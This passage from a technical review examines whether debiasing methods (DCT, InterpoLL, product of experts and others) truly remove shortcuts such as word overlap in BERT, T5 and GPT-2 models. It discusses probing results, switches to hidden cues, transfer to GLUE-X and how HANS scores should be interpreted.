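| Standard fine-tuning | 3.29 | 88.8% | 2.44 | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4% | 2.53 | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4% | 2.47 | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 93.3% | 2.70 | 84.2% | 64.9% |
| DCT | 2.79 | 85.4% | 1.88 | 84.2% | 68.3% |

The other three methods again made the shortcuts easier to extract, which supports Mendelson and Belinkov's finding. DCT made them harder to extract than standard fine-tuning did, including on FEVER, where compression for negative words fell from 2.57 to 2.21. DCT also raised the score on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 63.3% without losing accuracy on the development set, so a method can raise a challenge-set score without making shortcuts easier to extract.

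Most of DCT's gain on HANS comes from how it selects examples. Lyu and colleagues got a score of 63.2% with ordinary contrastive learning, which doesn't select examples to counter the shortcut, and about 66% with only one of DCT's two selection steps.

But DCT did not remove the shortcut. The probe still detected complete overlap 85% of the time, compared with 77% in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments on pretrained BERT. Reducing extractability also helped little on HANS, where DCT beat product of experts by only one point, and only after tuning on HANS. Its advantage in development accuracy was larger, at 2.6 points on MNLI and 4.9 on FEVER. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner representation, but confidence regularisation kept its full accuracy on MNLI with the highest compression of all, so a model can evidently encode a shortcut strongly without losing in-distribution accuracy.

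Results for InterpoLL further weaken the link between extractability and HANS scores. Korakakis and colleagues measured an overlap compression of 2.7 for InterpoLL and 2.9 for standard fine-tuning, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3. But InterpoLL raised the HANS score by 13 points, nearly twice as much as DCT did in its own paper. Confidence regularisation raised it by 9.5 points, with a compression of 4.5. (Their table lists identical values for product of experts and Just Train Twice on all three properties, so one of those rows may be a copying error.) Across these experiments, HANS scores rose whether extractability rose, fell or stayed about the same, so a HANS score is very weak evidence of whether the vectors still encode overlap.

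### Switching to a hidden shortcut

A model could also switch from the shortcut that a debiasing method targets to another one. This switch is hard to detect in MNLI or FEVER because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in either dataset. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built six datasets in which they knew both the correct rule and every shortcut they had added.

Each dataset has two labels and two artificial cues. The debiasing method receives accurate information about the known cue and none about the hidden cue. In the synonym dataset, the premise "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the hypothesis "What the group hate most is the illness" because the last words are synonyms. If the last words are antonyms, the pair is non-entailed. The known cue replaces "hate" with "like" in some entailed pairs and with "love" in some non-entailed ones. The hidden cue, which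 resembles word overlap, adds a phrase such as "What we think" or "What we believe" to both sentences. The phrases match in entailed pairs and differ in non-entailed ones.

At test time, the cues are independent of the correct label. The researchers measure how often the model's prediction agrees with a cue, which is 50% of the time for a model that ignores the cue and 100% for one that always follows it. The table shows how often BERT followed the hidden cue after training against the known cue, and its accuracy on examples with neither cue.

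| Task | Hidden cue, standard | Hidden cue, reweighting | Hidden cue, product of experts | Hidden cue, confidence regularisation | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Test sums for divisibility | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
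| Recognise synonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Resolve a pronoun | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

Reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated BERT's use of the known cue, bringing agreement close to 50% in every dataset. A challenge set for that cue would have shown a large improvement. But both methods increased BERT's use of the hidden cue in all six datasets, and accuracy on examples without cues fell or barely changed, except for a 2.5-point gain on synonyms.

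This makes sense because once using the known cue does little to reduce the loss, the model has to use something else, and the hidden cue is often easier to learn than the task. The switch was most extreme on the divisibility and pronoun tasks, which BERT couldn't learn. Confidence regularisation slightly reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six datasets, although Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently" increased it. This method lowers the model's confidence on examples with the known cue but directs it less strongly towards other features.

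Other datasets in the study contained only the known cue, so the model had no second cue to switch to. Product of experts raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2% on comparing two numbers, but lowered it from 85.3% to 69.8% on comparing two sums. Accuracy stayed at 50% on divisibility and rose only from 50.3% to 52.8% on the pronoun task. Removing a shortcut increases the training pressure to learn the task, but the model may still be unable to learn it.

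It is uncertain how far this applies to MNLI and FEVER. The artificial cues are much cleaner than word overlap or negation, and real datasets contain many more than two cues. BERT also gets more than three quarters of MNLI-hard right, so it can do much of the real task, and a substitute shortcut would help it less than on the pronoun task. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against hypothesis cues in MNLI, its HANS score fell by only 1.5 points, which does not clearly show a switch to word overlap. However, their test could only detect a switch between two shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

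Mislabelled examples may make a switch more likely. In the synonym dataset, Ravichander and colleagues found that models trained with reweighting or product of experts followed the hidden cue more often when more of the labels were wrong. MNLI's training labels are unchecked, so models debiased on it may have the same problem to some degree.

### Do the gains transfer to other test sets?

If debiasing taught a model more about inference or fact verification, the model should do better on test sets that weren't built around the known shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues tested this with stress tests, which contain examples designed to expose several weaknesses, and with GLUE-X, a collection of test data from other sources for common language tasks. The GLUE-X average covers six tasks, including MNLI, sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. In the table, RNF is a representation-neutralising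 method originally developed for fairness.

| BERT-base | HANS | MNLI stress test | FEVER-Symmetric | FEVER stress test | GLUE-X, MNLI | GLUE-X, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 62.4% | 62.9% | 55.9% | 62.8% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Minimax | 72.4% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Sanh and colleagues' weak model | 71.8% | 62.3% | 62.1% | 64.1% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
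| RNF | 69.9% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 66.5% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 71.5% | 72.4% |

The three earlier methods gained between 7.5 and 10 points on HANS, but only 0.1 to 0.6 on the GLUE-X average. They did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning on the MNLI stress test. On FEVER, they gained about six points on FEVER-Symmetric but less than two on the stress test. Mixup similarly gained 6.9 points on HANS but only 0.1 on GLUE-X.

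The GLUE-X average is a slightly unfair comparison because most of its tasks are not inference tasks, and their datasets may have weaker or different shortcuts. In the MNLI column alone, minimax gained 1.5 points and RNF 1.1, but Sanh and colleagues' method still gained only 0.2.

Debiasing can reduce a model's reliance on overlap and still produce only a small gain on other data. Suppose 1% of the pairs in a new dataset are non-entailed with complete overlap. If debiasing raises BERT's accuracy on them from 27% to 56%, about the improvement that Sanh and colleagues got on the non-entailed half of HANS, overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 points. If debiasing also makes the model slightly worse at ordinary pairs, the gain can disappear. The results are therefore compatible with a real improvement on a rare kind of example, but they are hard to reconcile with a large improvement in BERT's inference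 in general.

InterpoLL transferred better, gaining 3.1 points on the GLUE-X average, 3.6 on the MNLI stress test and 7.0 on the FEVER stress test. Its largest gain on GLUE-X, 4.1 points, was on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. It also gained 2.9 points on sentiment classification. Gains across these tasks suggest that InterpoLL improves training in a way that isn't specific to overlap or negation. InterpoLL's developers ran these experiments themselves and give no standard deviations for GLUE-X, so an independent replication would be useful.

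### Which correlations should a model ignore?

All of these tests assume that researchers can tell a shortcut from a legitimate feature. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard. They argue that in a task that requires real understanding of language, no single feature should give any information about the label. For a feature $x_i$ and $K$ labels, this means

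$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}.$$

They reason that a word's effect depends on its context. "Not" can appear in a claim that the evidence supports as easily as in one that it refutes, so if the word predicts "Refuted" in FEVER, the correlation must come from how people wrote the claims. On this view, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious, including those that nobody has noticed. In FEVER-Symmetric, no feature of the claim alone correlates with the label, and Wu and colleagues' $z$ statistic measures how far a feature departs from this standard.

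If this argument is right, HANS tests for only a few of the many correlations that a model could have learned from MNLI, so a high score doesn't show whether the model learned the others. The argument also implies that researchers can find shortcuts just by counting correlations, without judging which features matter.

However, a feature can be correlated with the label because of what it means. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors", but the same sentence with "certainly" does. "Probably" therefore predicts non-entailment in HANS, and a model that uses the word is doing what a careful reader would do. As Gardner and colleagues could reply, a complete dataset would also include entailed pairs containing "probably", such as pairs in which both sentences contain it, but no natural collection of sentences balances every word in this way. Joshi and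 colleagues make a similar point about word overlap, which, like negation, is relevant to the label but not enough to determine it.

For such features, the aim should be a model that gives the right answer when the rest of the sentence changes what the feature implies. It can't be a model whose vectors contain no trace of the feature. Challenge sets come closer than probes to measuring whether a model meets this aim, so the information that Mendelson and Belinkov found in debiased models is not by itself evidence of failure.

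### Newer and larger models

A higher score from a newer model is no easier to interpret. Korakakis and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of T5, an encoder-decoder model, and two sizes of GPT-2, a decoder-only model.

| Model | Parameters | HANS, standard | HANS, InterpoLL | FEVER-Symmetric, standard | FEVER-Symmetric, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 350 million | 61.2% | 67.8% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
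| GPT-2 large | 750 million | 70.8% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8% | 82.9% | 71.8% | 78.9% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 79.7% |

For T5-large and T5-3B, the training method affected challenge-set scores more than model size did. T5-3B has about four times as many parameters as T5-large, but after standard fine-tuning it scored only about one point higher on HANS and less than one point higher on FEVER-Symmetric. InterpoLL raised both models' scores on both tests by five to seven points.

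Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, tested models on HANS that mark the part of the premise that justifies their answer. They trained DeBERTa-large on the inference dataset ANLI. An ordinary DeBERTa classifier scored 79.1% on HANS. Their main model, JEDI, splits the premise into short spans that each express a fact and compares these with the hypothesis. It scored 76.9%, and a version that compares whole sentences scored 83.1%. A simpler model that labels words of the premise scored only 33.0%, although it was about as accurate as JEDI on ANLI (65.8% and 65.6%).

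Shallow heuristics alone can't explain the word-labelling model's 33.0% on HANS, although Popovič and Färber take the score as a sign that the model relies on them. A model that always followed the overlap heuristics would score 50%. To score 33%, a model also has to get at least a third of the entailed pairs wrong, although the heuristics label those correctly. A low HANS score therefore has to be interpreted as carefully as a high one. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs would have shown where the model went wrong.

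Large language models that were not fine-tuned on MNLI may score well on HANS partly because their training text included it. GPT-4o's 82% in Min, Yang and Wein's experiments is close to the score of T5-3B with InterpoLL, but HANS and the paper describing its templates have been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them. Researchers could check whether this raised its score by testing it on new sentences with the same constructions but different templates.
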